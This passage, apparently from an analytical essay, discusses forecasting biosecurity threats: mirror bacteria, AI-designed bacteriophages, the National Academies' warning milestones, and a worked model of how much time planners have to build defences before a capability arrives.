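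The arguments for the research are partly medical. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and tend not to provoke immune reactions, which could make them good drugs. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium where one speaker expected new drugs and materials such as mirror silk, and argued that making mirror life would greatly speed up their development. Scientists also hope to learn why life uses one handedness and not the other.

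Earlier enthusiasts thought mirror life would be safer than ordinary engineered organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes a proposal by Ed Regis and George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, to use it as a form of biology that couldn't interact with other life. The 2024 warning draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of interaction, because nothing could stop an organism that can't be infected or digested. No measured trend would have predicted this reversal, which came from thinking harder about a familiar fact.

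*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concludes that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. This seems the right place to draw the line, because most of the promised medical uses need only the molecules. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though the synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it would be a mistake.

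### What has happened since the warning

Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the risk in a report that year, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester, and then in Singapore in September 2026. RAND proposed that the United States work with China and other scientific powers to stop anyone from creating mirror life. None of these actions is a binding ban.

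*Mint* claimed in May 2026 that the scientists had halted progress and that the moratorium had held. Adamala's change of course suggests that the warning influenced people. But the absence of a mirror bacterium 17 months after the warning is not evidence that restraint worked, because the scientists themselves estimated that nobody could make one that soon. The Japanese symposium on synthesizing mirror life suggests that interest hasn't disappeared.

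The estimate has hardly changed. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, RAND, November 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. If that range was right in December 2024 and nothing unexpected happened, it should have been about 8 to 28 years by November 2026. Progress may have been slower than the scientists expected, but it is more likely that nobody recalculated. Forecasting a calendar date, such as "not before 2034", avoids this problem because the remaining time shrinks each year unless somebody gives a reason to move the date.

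### Judging a capability without a trendline

A forecaster who has no past data to extrapolate can instead list what is still missing. The National Academies committee named four developments that would be worrying, and the phage result is a partial test of them.

| Development to watch for | What the phage experiment showed |
|---|---|
| AI models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease | Nothing about disease in people |
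| AI design of fully replicating infectious agents | Achieved for phages, with a known phage as the template |
| Designs that need hardly any laboratory testing | Not achieved, since 269 of 285 designs failed |
| Better automated laboratories directed by AI | Nothing |

The list is longer for mirror bacteria. Researchers have made mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids and have begun work on mirror enzymes, according to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, but nobody has made a complete cell that can sustain and copy itself. Progress on the easier steps matters little until someone can do the hardest one, as in the bottleneck model of an attack.

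To estimate a date, a forecaster needs to know which gaps remain and which of them people are trying to close for other reasons. Drug companies have reasons to improve mirror molecules even if no one wants a mirror cell. The last step, assembling a living organism, has fewer other uses, so restraint is more likely to delay it.

Designing viruses is different, because nearly everything still needed to do it has a legitimate use. Phage designers want to treat infections, and vaccine researchers want to predict how viruses behave. In her review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran expected automated laboratories to spread within 6 to 18 months and called data a significant bottleneck. The National Academies committee agreed about data, yet it recommended that the US government fund large biological datasets suited to AI, because medicine needs them. Not all of that data would help anyone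 design a dangerous virus, but the committee was in effect proposing to weaken one of the obstacles its reassurance depended on.

The next step is to choose milestones that outsiders can observe. The committee proposed tracking what data are available, since models can't learn without data. That indicator gave no warning of the phage result because the phage genomes were already available. It may work better for human viruses because the missing data would take years to collect.

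RAND's researchers doubt that milestones would help much with mirror life, because they see few reliable early warning signs. Spending may be an exception. If the first mirror bacterium requires large investments, a civilian project should leave evidence in grants, job advertisements and orders for unusual materials, though a secret state programme might not.

### How much time is left to decide

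A milestone is useful only if it comes early enough for a defence to be ready. The time left to decide is

$$\text{time to decide} = \text{years until the threat arrives} - \text{years needed to build the defence}$$

Suppose a threat is estimated to be 10 years away and the defence to take 8 years. That leaves 2 years to decide. If the threat is really 8 years away, or the defence really takes 10 years, work has to start today. A milestone that comes 5 years before the threat would be 3 years too late to start on an 8-year defence.

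Estimates usually come as ranges, and the midpoint is a poor guide to when to start work on a defence. Suppose, as a simplification of the estimate for mirror life, that a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 30 years from now, and that the defence still takes 8 years.

| Work on the defence starts | Defence is ready | Chance that the threat arrives first |
|---|---|---|
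| Within 2 years | By year 10 | 0% |
| In year 4 | Year 12 | 10% |
| In year 7 | Year 15 | 25% |
| In year 12 | Year 20 | 50% |

A planner who used the midpoint, 20 years, would think the decision could wait 12 years, but waiting that long would leave only an even chance of being ready. Work has to begin in year 4 to keep the chance of being late to 10%. At that point a mirror bacterium would still be at least six years away, and there might be no new evidence to show a sceptical finance ministry.

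In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the phages. She wants a layered defence in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced". In a press release about a study she led, RAND (2026) lists protections such as screening DNA customers, detecting misuse of AI models and responding quickly to outbreaks, and cautions that some will take years to build. Her argument holds even if the phages themselves are harmless, as long as the time from a harmless demonstration to a harmful one could be shorter than the time it takes to build the defence. The committee's experience in 2025 is a reason not to count on a long interval.

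Early preparation is less likely to be wasted if the defences have other uses. Kaelber argues that protection against AI-designed viruses mostly means being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. Better vaccines and faster detection would therefore be worth having even if AI never produced a dangerous virus.

A defence against mirror bacteria may be impossible to build in time. *Microbial Primer* concludes that, on current evidence, neither containment nor medical countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If this is right, there is no known upper limit on how many years a defence would take, and a longer warning helps only if people use it to prevent the bacteria from being made.

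Whether restraint can work depends on who wants the capability. *Mint* attributes the pause in mirror-life research to five conditions: scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, the field was small, it had no commercial funding, no state was racing to be first, and its pioneers were willing to give up their own work. A similar pause is much less likely for AI tools that design proteins and viruses, because they already attract companies, doctors and governments. Planners will have to rely mainly on defences against misuse of these tools, and the time needed to build those defences matters more than the exact year the next capability arrives.
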